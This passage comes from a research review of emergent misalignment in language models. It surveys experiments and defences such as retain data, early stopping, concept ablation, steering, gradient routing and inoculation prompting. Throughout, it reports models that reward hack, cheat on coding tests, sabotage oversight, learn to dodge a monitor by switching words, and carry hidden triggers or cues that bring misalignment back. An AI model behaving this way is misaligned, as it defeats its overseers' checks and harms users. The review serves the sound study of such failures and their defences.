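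The researchers selected these features for their ability to control misalignment, so the features should be expected to do so. As a check, Vetter and colleagues tested random features from among those that training had changed most. These almost never produced coherent misalignment, with an average best rate of 0.2% or less in three models, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen for their meaning. Only about a fifth of the chosen features had any effect, though, and how much training had changed a feature didn't predict how well it worked. One feature in Gemma 3 was much stronger, raising misalignment to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning.

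*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides better evidence that the trait existed beforehand. It looked for the trait in a model that had received no harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, so the difference in its activations reflected the described speaker rather than the content of the answer. The directions found this way in four unrelated fields overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would. Adding them to the model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

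Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning prevented both broad misalignment and reckless advice in the field the model was training on. The score for that advice fell from 0.902 to zero. Perhaps the model could learn to give the advice only by adopting the reckless character, as the argument implies. But the advice and misalignment scores come from the same alignment rating, so anything that generally improves the model's answers would lower both. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the fine-tuned model no longer depended on them entirely.

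If a broad trait must exist before narrow examples can bring it out, models at different stages of pretraining should respond differently to the same examples. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code made some pretraining checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and that the effect changed direction several times during pretraining. The paper conjectures that the relevant representations can suddenly break and recover. This fits the idea that the trait must come first, but it fits poorly with a simple account in which a model learns about villains early and keeps that knowledge.

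### Joining two behaviours on purpose

All of these studies have to infer what a model learned in pretraining. *Behavioral Couplings* instead adds the link between two behaviours deliberately, then tests whether training on one brings out the other. The researchers invented three characters:

- Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.
- Quanquer studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity.
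- Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships.

Researchers trained two models on 1,000 documents about each of three characters, such as encyclopedia entries and news articles, mixed with ordinary web text. The documents alone changed the models' behaviour very little. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first of a character's behaviours. For example, a model fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck also encouraged users to let their friendships fade. Across the three characters and both models, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to elicit it. Without the documents, the same fine-tuning never produced it.

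Since only the documents differed, they must have caused the second behaviour. The effect was fairly selective. When Quanquer's model was fine-tuned to be interested in chemistry or artificial intelligence, rather than quantum mechanics, it declared plans for conquest at most 10% of the time. For Acaciawl, though, the researchers had written some of this selectivity into the instructions for the documents by specifying that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Ordinary pretraining data rarely describes a character so explicitly, and each behaviour had only ten test questions, so the rates could be quite different in practice.

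These links can form chains. The researchers added documents about a new character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky 64% of the time, although no document mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky. A developer could read every training document without finding one that explained this behaviour.

Even without fine-tuning, instructing the model to show the first behaviour produced the second in 45% to 56% of answers on average. Unlearning the second behaviour in advance stopped it from appearing after fine-tuning, but this requires knowing about that behaviour beforehand.

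The links also don't seem to be simple overlaps between two directions in the model. The researchers found the direction for each behaviour, removed the part of the first that pointed along the second, and added the remainder to the model's activations. The second behaviour still appeared, reaching 60% to 80% in the settings with the strongest effect.

### How uneven the effect is

The argument explains why a model might learn a broad trait. After fine-tuning, the model seems to act like a villain more often, especially on certain questions, rather than becoming one entirely. A thorough villain would give bad answers to nearly everything, but Zhang and colleagues found that the effect varied greatly between questions. They also found that the activations a prompt produced before fine-tuning could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the answers would be afterwards.

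Different training sets also lead to different faults. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored zero on the main test of broad misalignment, but they became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Models also differ in how readily a fault spreads. Mukherjee and colleagues found that as unsafe sports advice became more common, unsafe medical advice increased much more slowly in OLMo 3 than in the other four models.

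The evidence is mixed for one prediction of the persona account. If bad examples are evidence about what kind of character is speaking, bad advice in four fields should be stronger evidence than the same amount in one. In the persona-subspace experiments, training on four fields gave 26.9% misaligned answers and training on one gave 15.4% on average, but the difference could easily be chance. Training on a mixture of just code and financial advice gave 41%. The paper's main measure, based on the probability the model assigns to misaligned replies, showed a small extra effect from combining the four fields, but comparing those replies with aligned ones reversed the result in one of the two analyses.

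### Good traits spread too

The argument also applies to good traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* by giving two models the same reinforcement learning for 95% of their training. For the remaining 5%, one model continued with the standard data, and the other practised health conversations with rewards for beneficial behaviour.

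The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of those improvements were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on one test. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40%. Its score on a test of general misalignment rose only from 84% to 87.7%, which could be chance. The training subject was narrow, but the reward was for fairly general beneficial behaviour, so this spread is less surprising than training on insecure code leading a model to praise dictators.

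In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Mistral model on narrower examples. The model originally tried to help with any request. They trained it on 500 good responses to requests about either harassment or illegal acts, plus 500 ordinary helpful answers. It became safer in general, including in categories the researchers had filtered out of the training data, such as weapons. Some of this improvement could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind, although the helpful answers should have discouraged that.

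Their other result is harder to explain by refusal. They wrote the good responses to follow one of four sets of principles, three based on ethical theories and one on deference to humans. A model trained on consequentialist responses to a single kind of harmful request agreed with consequentialist statements more than with ones that put moral rules first. The examples had taught it a view about ethics as well as how to handle harassment. How well this worked depended on the principles, and the set that made a model safest after broad training wasn't always the one that generalized best from narrow training.

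## Limiting an update with extra data and internal constraints

When a narrow rule and a broad trait both fit the training examples, a developer who wants only the narrow rule has to add something that distinguishes the two. The main methods differ in what the developer needs beforehand.

| Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Retain data | Examples of the behaviour to protect |
| Early stopping | A test that detects the side effect |
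| Removing or adding a direction | A way to find the unwanted trait in the model's activations |
| Gradient routing | Labels for at least some examples of the unwanted behaviour |

### Retain data and its weight

The firm's two thousand refusals include no medical questions, so the obvious remedy is to add some, along with the answers the assistant should keep giving. These examples form a retain set, R. The developer can train the model on the retained answers, penalize it for moving away from its original replies to the same questions, or do both:

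L = L_task + μ L_retain + λ × average over x in R of D_KL( f₀(· | x) ‖ f(· | x) )

L_task is the prediction error on the refusals, and L_retain is the error on the retained answers. As in Zhao and colleagues' persona-preserving penalty, f₀ is the model before training and f is the model during training. That penalty in effect used prompts under the default prefix as its retain set. The weights μ and λ set how much the retain set counts.

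How much the weight matters depends on whether the model can tell the two kinds of question apart. The two-weight model can, so with any positive penalty on medical changes, training eventually reaches the solution that affects only legal questions. Suppose instead that a model had to give legal and medical questions the same refusal score, *s*, and that the firm wanted 1 for legal questions and 0 for medical ones. Training would minimize

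(s − 1)² + λs²

which gives s = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1 both scores are 0.91, and with λ = 9 both are 0.1, so changing the weight only exchanges one error for the other. Language models probably fall somewhere in between, and they train for a limited time, so developers have to find a good weight by experiment.

A retain set does little to prevent off-target changes inside the intended scope. If the legal refusals are rude, adding polite medical answers might help, but the loss doesn't directly penalize rude replies to legal questions.

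### The retain set as a proxy

In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven methods that use a retain set, which they call alignment data. They kept this set below 25% of the training data and left out many of the contexts where side effects appeared, because real developers can't cover every such context.

In their first setting, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, aiming for a model that gave bad advice about medicine but behaved well on everything else. The alignment data was about 300 helpful, honest and harmless replies. In the second, they trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which any answer the user proposed was correct, as in Zhao and colleagues' sycophancy experiment. The model got better at mathematics, even at a related operation that was not in the training data, but it also began to confirm wrong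 answers about mathematics, capital cities and medicine. The alignment data for this setting was a set of replies correcting users who were wrong about capital cities.

The methods included mixing in the alignment data, giving it extra weight, penalizing divergence on it, and keeping the model's activations on it close to their original values. Another method, gradient projection, removed the part of each task gradient that pointed along the gradients of the alignment data. This makes the dot product of the two gradients zero, which should prevent spillover onto the alignment examples themselves if the step is small enough.

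Simply mixing in the data didn't prevent the side effects. The model learned the alignment examples but generalized poorly from them, and weighting them heavily enough to stop the misalignment made it worse at its task. The divergence penalty gave a better trade-off than the more sophisticated methods, and longer training improved it further. No method removed the trade-off, and results in the sycophancy setting varied a lot between runs.

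The likely reason is that a retain set is itself a proxy for everything the developer wants to leave unchanged. Corrections about capital cities fit the rule "tell people when they are wrong", but also the narrower rule "tell people when they are wrong about capitals". When Azarbal and colleagues varied the subject of the corrections, only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy about greatest common divisors.

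They reproduced the problem in a toy task by training a model to assign colours to points according to a trigger word. When they then reversed two colours only for words about positive emotions, accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training set restored the right colours for that word but barely helped the omitted categories. Adding five words from a single category improved the other categories too. A retain set evidently needs some variety before a model will generalize from it. If the firm adds only medical questions, its model could learn to decline every question meant for a professional other than a doctor.

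### Choosing which examples to add

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues got better results from mixing in extra data in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, using 5,400 examples of each. They then measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions, where such answers should be rare, and in the trained field, where they should stay common because that was the task. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

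| Defence | Misaligned, general | Misaligned, trained field | Incoherent, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Divergence penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| 5% random benign examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% selected benign examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |

To select examples, the researchers looked for answers that an aligned model found much more probable than deliberately misaligned models did. If ℓ_a and ℓ_m are the average prediction errors of the aligned and misaligned models on an answer, its score is

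(ℓ_m − ℓ_a) / (ℓ_a + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops very predictable answers from dominating. The researchers removed refusals from the top of the list, because adding too many made the models less coherent. They also never used misaligned models trained on the dataset they were defending against. Examples chosen with models trained on bad advice still reduced misalignment from insecure code from 4.0% to 0.3%, so a developer who uses this method has to foresee broad misalignment but not the field it will come from.

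Mixing worked much better here than for Azarbal and colleagues, although both studies added around 300 examples. The way they measured misalignment may explain some of the difference. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100, while Azarbal and colleagues used a threshold of 80, which counts much milder faults. The added examples also differed, and Azarbal and colleagues got better results when they switched to a more diverse set. Neither study tested for misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data, which *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports can survive common defences.

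The divergence penalty in the table also differs from the one in the combined loss because Kaczér and colleagues calculated it on the harmful training examples. It therefore directly opposed the change they were training for, and misalignment in the trained field fell by nearly half. The same penalty blocked some harmless learning. On algebra problems where the usual symbols had new meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy, while the penalized model stayed at 0–1%. But the penalty slightly improved accuracy on questions in Faroese, so how much it interferes with learning depends heavily on the task. All of these language-model and algebra results come from single runs.

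A penalty that keeps a model's replies to neutral prompts close to the original can discourage wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. Riché and colleagues compared several methods in nine setups that each paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one setup, the model was meant to start answering everyone in French without becoming misaligned, but the penalty discourages both changes. This method did worst of the four established ones on average, though the researchers warn that the confidence intervals are wide.

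### Stopping early

If a model learns its task before the side effect appears, the developer can stop training in between. This requires no extra training data, but the developer has to test for the side effect at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested this on models trained to write insecure code. Emergent misalignment appeared in 7 of 23 runs with open models. For each of the seven, the researchers identified the last checkpoint that was not significantly more misaligned than the same model trained on secure code. In five runs, that checkpoint had at least 90% of the final skill at writing insecure code, and in the other two it had 75% and 87%. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run reached 93% after 8 of its 40 training steps.

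This result is encouraging because stopping early didn't help at all in the two-weight model. In these runs, most of the side effect came at the end.

However, "not significantly more misaligned" is a weaker claim than "safe". Among the fully trained models, a gap of 1.34 points on a ten-point scale did not count as misalignment in one run because the scores were noisy, while a gap of 1.02 did in another. More checkpoints would therefore pass a noisier test. The early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts.

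Stopping training early doesn't always separate the task from the side effect. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task, and none had an acceptable checkpoint with 90% of the skill. This may be partly because the test covered harm and human safety, which bad medical advice directly concerns. Truthfulness was easier to protect in the insecure-code experiment, where 11 of the 13 runs that became less truthful had an acceptable checkpoint, with 99% of the skill on average. In the other two, truthfulness declined from the start, so stopping in time would have left one model with 6% of the skill and the other with none.

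OpenAI's fine-tuning service provided no checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and its misalignment fell by 76.5%. Mukherjee and colleagues found much less benefit from gentler training, so it is probably worth testing a few learning rates on the model in question before relying on this method.

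### Removing a direction during training

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, or CAFT, stops a model from using an unwanted concept while it learns:

1. The developer finds directions in the model's activations that represent the concept. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder and have people interpret its features.
2. During fine-tuning, the developer removes those directions from the activations. For a direction *v* of length 1, the activations *h* become h − (h · v)v.
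3. The gradients pass through the same operation, so training can't reduce the loss by strengthening the concept along *v*.
4. After training, the model runs normally, without the removal.

According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models its inventors tested, which had 24 and 32 billion parameters. It also gave a better trade-off with task performance than early stopping did, but it requires repeating the interpretive work for every new model. In the nine setups of Riché and colleagues, CAFT did worse than preventative steering on average, though the uncertainty was again large.

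Removal is only as selective as the directions. Suppose the wanted skill depends on a direction *w*, also of length 1, and let *c* be the cosine similarity between *w* and *v*. After the removal, the part of *w* that remains has length

√(1 − c²)

If c is 0.5, then 87% of the length remains, which may barely affect the model. If c is 0.9, only 44% remains, and if the two directions are identical, nothing remains. The last case may be realistic, because *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that removing the reckless-speaker directions also stopped the model from learning the reckless advice.

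### Adding the unwanted direction instead

Preventative steering takes the opposite approach and strengthens the unwanted trait during training. In the version that Kaczér and colleagues tested, the developer first has the model answer a set of questions under an "evil" system prompt and a helpful one, and keeps the questions where both prompts had the intended effect. The persona vector *e* is the average difference between the activations on the evil answers and on the helpful ones. During fine-tuning, the activations at one layer become

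h + αe

where α sets the strength of the steering. The researchers used α = 5. When training ends, the developer stops adding the vector.

Adding the vector during training reduces the pressure on the model to learn the trait. A model that the vector has already made evil assigns high probability to harmful answers, so it can fit the training examples without becoming evil in its own parameters. Removing the vector after training should then remove most of the trait.

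In Qwen2.5-7B, steering prevented more general misalignment on average than the other methods did. The model kept nearly all of its narrow misalignment on insecure code, but on legal advice the rate of narrow misalignment fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. Perhaps giving bad legal advice uses the evil direction more than writing flawed code does. Steering did no comparable damage to harmless tasks in ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on the Faroese questions rose from 41.6% to 48.8%.

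Steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. With steering at α = 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at α = 5 it fell to 38%. Mixing in benign examples did not cause this problem. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from solutions it writes itself, and a model steered towards evil probably writes too few good ones for the reward to reinforce.

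Neither method takes much computing time. Calculating the persona vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor, and mixing in 5% more data makes training about 5% longer. CAFT takes more of people's time if they have to interpret features by hand.

### Confining what a model learns

Gradient routing controls where in the network a model learns something, instead of preventing the model from learning it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) run each example through the whole network as usual. They then multiply some of the gradients by zero, so the example updates only certain parameters. If all the examples of an unwanted behaviour update the same region, the developer can delete that region afterwards.

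They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove what it knew about stories that mention forests or trees. They added neurons and trained the model from scratch, sending updates from those stories mainly to the new neurons. They then deleted the new neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories.

Whenever some forest stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more of the model's knowledge of forests than filtering did. A filter misses unlabelled stories, so the model still learns about forests from them. Cloud and colleagues attribute gradient routing's advantage to "absorption", in which training on the labelled stories creates forest features in the new neurons. The model then uses those features for the unlabelled stories too, which reduces the need to learn them elsewhere. Gradient routing also worsened performance on other stories, and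 the effect grew with the amount of data routed.

In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the region initially increased the prediction error more on ordinary text than on hazardous biology. Retraining repaired most of the damage on both. For biology, they retrained on two hazardous examples to see how easily the knowledge returned. The error ended 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

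In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method by masking the gradients of the parameters themselves. They also switched off the removable region on some of the data they wanted to keep, which teaches the rest of the model to work without that region. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

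The researchers then removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The resulting model predicted biology articles worse than a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment, but predicted articles on the other three subjects better. The penalty was equivalent to about 5% of the computing used in training. The largest model had only 254 million parameters, and the researchers measured prediction error rather than dangerous abilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules, which a developer can switch on or off separately. Letting restricted data also update the shared parameters makes the model better at the restricted subject but makes that subject harder to isolate.

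### Routing reward hacks

Both of those methods route data during pretraining. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply routing after pretraining. They add two sets of neurons, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. When a monitor flags a reply as reward hacking, only the forget adapter learns from it. All other replies update both adapters. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

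The usual alternative is to penalize the flagged replies, but this can teach a model to avoid detection. In one toy task, a small model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" when it said what colour a banana is. The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed", so when flagged replies were penalized, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently.

The results were similar when Qwen3-8B trained on arithmetic puzzles and could cheat in three ways, only one of which the monitor detected. When training penalized the detected cheat, the model stopped using it but removed a rule from the puzzle in about 26% of its replies. When training used gradient routing and the forget adapter was then deleted, the model almost never cheated. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement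 learning. With preventative steering, the model cheated more and learned less of the task than with gradient routing.

With gradient routing, undetected cheats never became common in the puzzle experiment, so it doesn't show that deleting the adapter removes them. This may be because the detected cheat was already earning full reward, so trying others could not increase it. In a more direct test of removal, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding transcripts, half of which contained reward hacking, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. When given a prompt urging it to cheat, the model trained with routing cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data and 80% for one trained with both adapters but no routing. The labelled hacks were a random sample, though, so the unlabelled ones were of the same kinds. A monitor that misses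 a whole category would be a harder test. Most of the methods also led to little cheating without the prompt urging it, and each method had only one training run.

Routing can also damage the intended skill. Unflagged replies update both adapters, so some of what the model learns about the real task may be lost when the forget adapter is removed. To limit this, the researchers regularly trained the retain adapter on its own. Without that step, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six toy environments. If the model starts cheating in every reply, it also stops producing honest solutions to learn from.

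### Side effects that nobody foresaw

CAFT and preventative steering both need a direction for the unwanted trait, which is a problem if the model doesn't have the trait yet. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text in a cipher it couldn't use beforehand, hoping it would learn French but not the cipher. Prompts couldn't bring out the unwanted trait in this setup or in two others. Preventative steering worked in two of the three, and CAFT was among the weaker methods.

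Gradient routing sometimes affects concepts that the developer didn't label. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's activations, that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This is useful if the developer labelled one dangerous virus and would have labelled its relatives too, but less useful if the model needs the related knowledge. A hospital, for example, would want to keep most of what a model knows about vaccines. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge.

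Retain data specifies what to keep, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate every way an update could spoil it. OpenAI could not have built a goblin vector, labelled goblin replies or tested for goblins at each checkpoint before someone suspected a goblin problem. A divergence penalty on ordinary conversations would have discouraged mentions of both goblins and pigeons there anyway. It would not have removed goblins from the Nerdy personality, where the reward favoured them, and it would have hindered any improvement that OpenAI wanted in ordinary conversations.

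## Naming the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting aims for the same effect as preventative steering, but uses an instruction written in ordinary language. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait to the training examples, trains as usual, and leaves the instruction out once people start using the model. The method needs no retain set, new loss or access to the model's activations, but the developer has to know which trait to ask for. Two groups published it in October 2025, after discovering that they were testing the same idea.

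### Spanish in capital letters

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested two traits that always occurred together in the training data. They had GPT-4o rewrite solutions to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. After ordinary training, the model showed both habits on unrelated questions. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" on every example, and removed the prompt afterwards. The resulting model almost never spoke Spanish but still often wrote in capitals, although every training answer was in Spanish. Training with an instruction to use capitals instead produced a model that wrote Spanish with normal capitalization.

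The method also works when the traits occur in separate examples. On a training set that was half Spanish and half French, GPT-4.1 learned to answer in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. Adding a French instruction to the French half instead made it reliably answer in Spanish.

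Naming the unwanted trait can weaken learning of the wanted one, though. GPT-4.1 learned less well to write in capitals when trained with the Spanish instruction than without it. In a repeat on a small Qwen model, 75% of answers were in English and in capitals when the test prompt asked for a helpful and concise assistant, but 35% were when the prompt left out the request to be concise.

### Why asking for a trait might stop a model learning it

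Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Training changes a model most when the reply it has to learn was improbable, so a reply that was already likely creates little pressure for a general change.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose that the log-odds of answering in Spanish are *b* + *c*, where *b* applies to every conversation and *c* only to conversations with the training prompt. The probability of Spanish is then

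p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c))

Let *b* start at −5, so the untrained model answers in Spanish 0.7% of the time. For a prompt that asks for Spanish, *c* starts at 8, which raises the probability *p* to 95% before training. Each training step raises *b* and *c* equally, in proportion to 1 − *p*, and training stops when *p* reaches 99%, at log-odds of 4.6.

Without a prompt, *b* has to rise from −5 to 4.6, and the model then speaks Spanish to everyone. With the prompt, the first training step is about 21 times smaller. The log-odds only have to rise from 3 to 4.6, and *b* accounts for half of that increase. It ends at −4.2, so the model speaks Spanish 1.5% of the time once the prompt is removed. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so their log-odds have to rise by the full 9.6, and *b* again accounts for half.

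| System prompt in training | Spanish without the prompt | Capitals without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| An unrelated sentence | 45% | 45% |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 1.5% | 45% |

The numbers are invented, but they separate two effects. First, a prompt that already produces the trait leaves the model little to learn. Second, any fixed prompt, regardless of its content, makes part of what the model learns depend on that prompt being present. This second effect is the conditionalization that Riché and Warncke described, and it weakens wanted traits as well as unwanted ones when the prompt is absent.

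Tan and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from the prompt's meaning by comparing several prompts during training on insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment. One prompt described a model that often writes code with subtle errors but is otherwise helpful and honest. A placebo prompt with nearly the same wording said only that users often ask the model for code. The first prompt prevented most of the misalignment, but the placebo did not.

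They also taught a Qwen model to associate "You are Bob" with Spanish and "You are Alice" with capital letters. "You are Bob" then worked about as well against Spanish as a direct instruction, while "You are Alice" worked less well against capital letters. In a similar experiment, "You are Alice" protected against German only if earlier training had linked Alice to German. The words were the same in both cases, so the learned association must have made the difference.

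Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea across many prompts. Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. The fifth case fits this explanation less well, because none of their prompts made the base version of Qwen 2 cheat on coding problems before training, yet some still worked. They suspect that this model didn't follow instructions yet.

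A model with safety training may not follow prompts that ask for the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues found that their prompts often failed to elicit harmful advice, perhaps because the model refused before fine-tuning. They tried ten rewordings, and the one that asked for a "villainous and wicked advisor" produced the most misalignment.

The choice of a single word can matter in ways that its meaning doesn't easily explain. Tan and colleagues found that the training prompt "You are malicious" prevented nearly all emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" prevented much less. In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model with a system prompt to love owls. After this training, GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. A training prompt about hating owls blocked this increase, but one about loving birds did not.

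### Insecure code, cheating and flattery

Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment using three datasets: insecure code, answers that game a test, and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers for all three. Without the prompt, the models still wrote insecure code, gamed low-stakes tests and professed odd tastes. This is close to the result a developer would want when teaching only the narrow behaviour. The prompt may have worked because it named the broad trait but not the narrow one.

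The prompt can even describe a trait that the developer hasn't found yet. In one experiment, half of the coding examples contained a secret trigger and insecure code, and the other half contained secure code. The researchers gave every example a prompt that described the assistant as evil only when the user's message contained an unusual token. After training, the trigger had little effect, although the prompt hadn't identified it. Prompts that mentioned malice but no trigger were much less effective.

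Wichers and colleagues focused on whether a model still learns the intended skill. They trained the base version of Qwen 2 on solutions that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer and failed on other inputs. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even though every training solution was hard-coded. The model could still use those examples to learn Python syntax and how to respond to a request.

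In a second task, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings in training and low ones in the test. A training prompt that stated this false pattern recovered most of the lost accuracy, while one about food recovered much less. A model trained on toxic Reddit replies was also less abusive afterwards if its training prompts had asked for rudeness.

The method can be fragile. The sycophancy experiment again used greatest-common-divisor problems that users had solved correctly. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's later tendency to confirm wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Preliminary results on cheating and toxicity also suggested that the protection weakens as training continues. However, adding the instruction to clean examples did not significantly harm performance on the main tasks, so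 developers don't have to identify every bad example first.

These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tried the method in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, where models that learned to cheat also became more broadly misaligned. According to *Conditional misalignment*, telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the broad misalignment by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that pretraining leads a model to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission to cheat interrupts this association. Anthropic has since adopted the method for training Claude, and Africa and Holmes report that the company used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite work by Wong and colleagues in which the method only partly protected against reward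 hacking itself, which is a separate goal from preventing the hacking from spreading into general misalignment.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

In the example above, the model still speaks Spanish 99% of the time when the training prompt is present. That is harmless, but if the trait were malice, a user who happened to write something like the training prompt might bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* investigates this possibility for inoculation and for two other common remedies, mixing in benign data and training on benign data afterwards.

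Its simplest experiment used recipes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to generic questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. They then adapted the questions to the sea:

| Generic question | Misaligned | Sea version | Misaligned |
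|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | In the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Guests for a dinner party | 0% | For a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
| Bored on a road trip | 0% | Bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

The researchers selected these three pairs from eight, so the average effect may be smaller. As expected, the model learned a condition, because the training recipes treated fish dishes differently. But when the condition was met, the model's behaviour extended well beyond poisoning recipes, to advice about money and boredom.

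In the second experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models without a system prompt, and with system prompt instructions to give the answer as a Python string inside a template.

| Model | No system prompt, any mix up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | At most 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
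| GPT-4.1 | At most 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% made little difference to GPT-4o's average misalignment rate, although the rates for individual questions sometimes rose and then fell. Even a mix with 5% insecure code left some misalignment. The helpful conversations came from a different source and looked nothing like the coding tasks, so the format alone distinguished the two. A small share of bad data can therefore have nearly the same effect as a large one when the coding format is present, because the good examples don't show different behavior in that format.

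Further training on benign data worked much better, at least against this cue. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone, the researchers trained it on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers then fell to nearly zero without the Python prompt and to 0.41% with it. The cue still raised the rate about tenfold, but misaligned answers occurred on only two of the eight questions.

The same paper also re-examines training on requests for flawed code for a security course, which had seemed to prevent misalignment. When the researchers added a note about preparing class materials to general questions, GPT-4.1 trained on these requests gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code gave almost none. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

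Inoculation produced the most unpredictable cues. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model they had trained on insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt. In the later experiments, harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" had the same effect. They did not bring out misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code. The harmless prompts may have this effect because they resemble the system prompts in the training examples, which were all short descriptions of what kind of assistant the model was.

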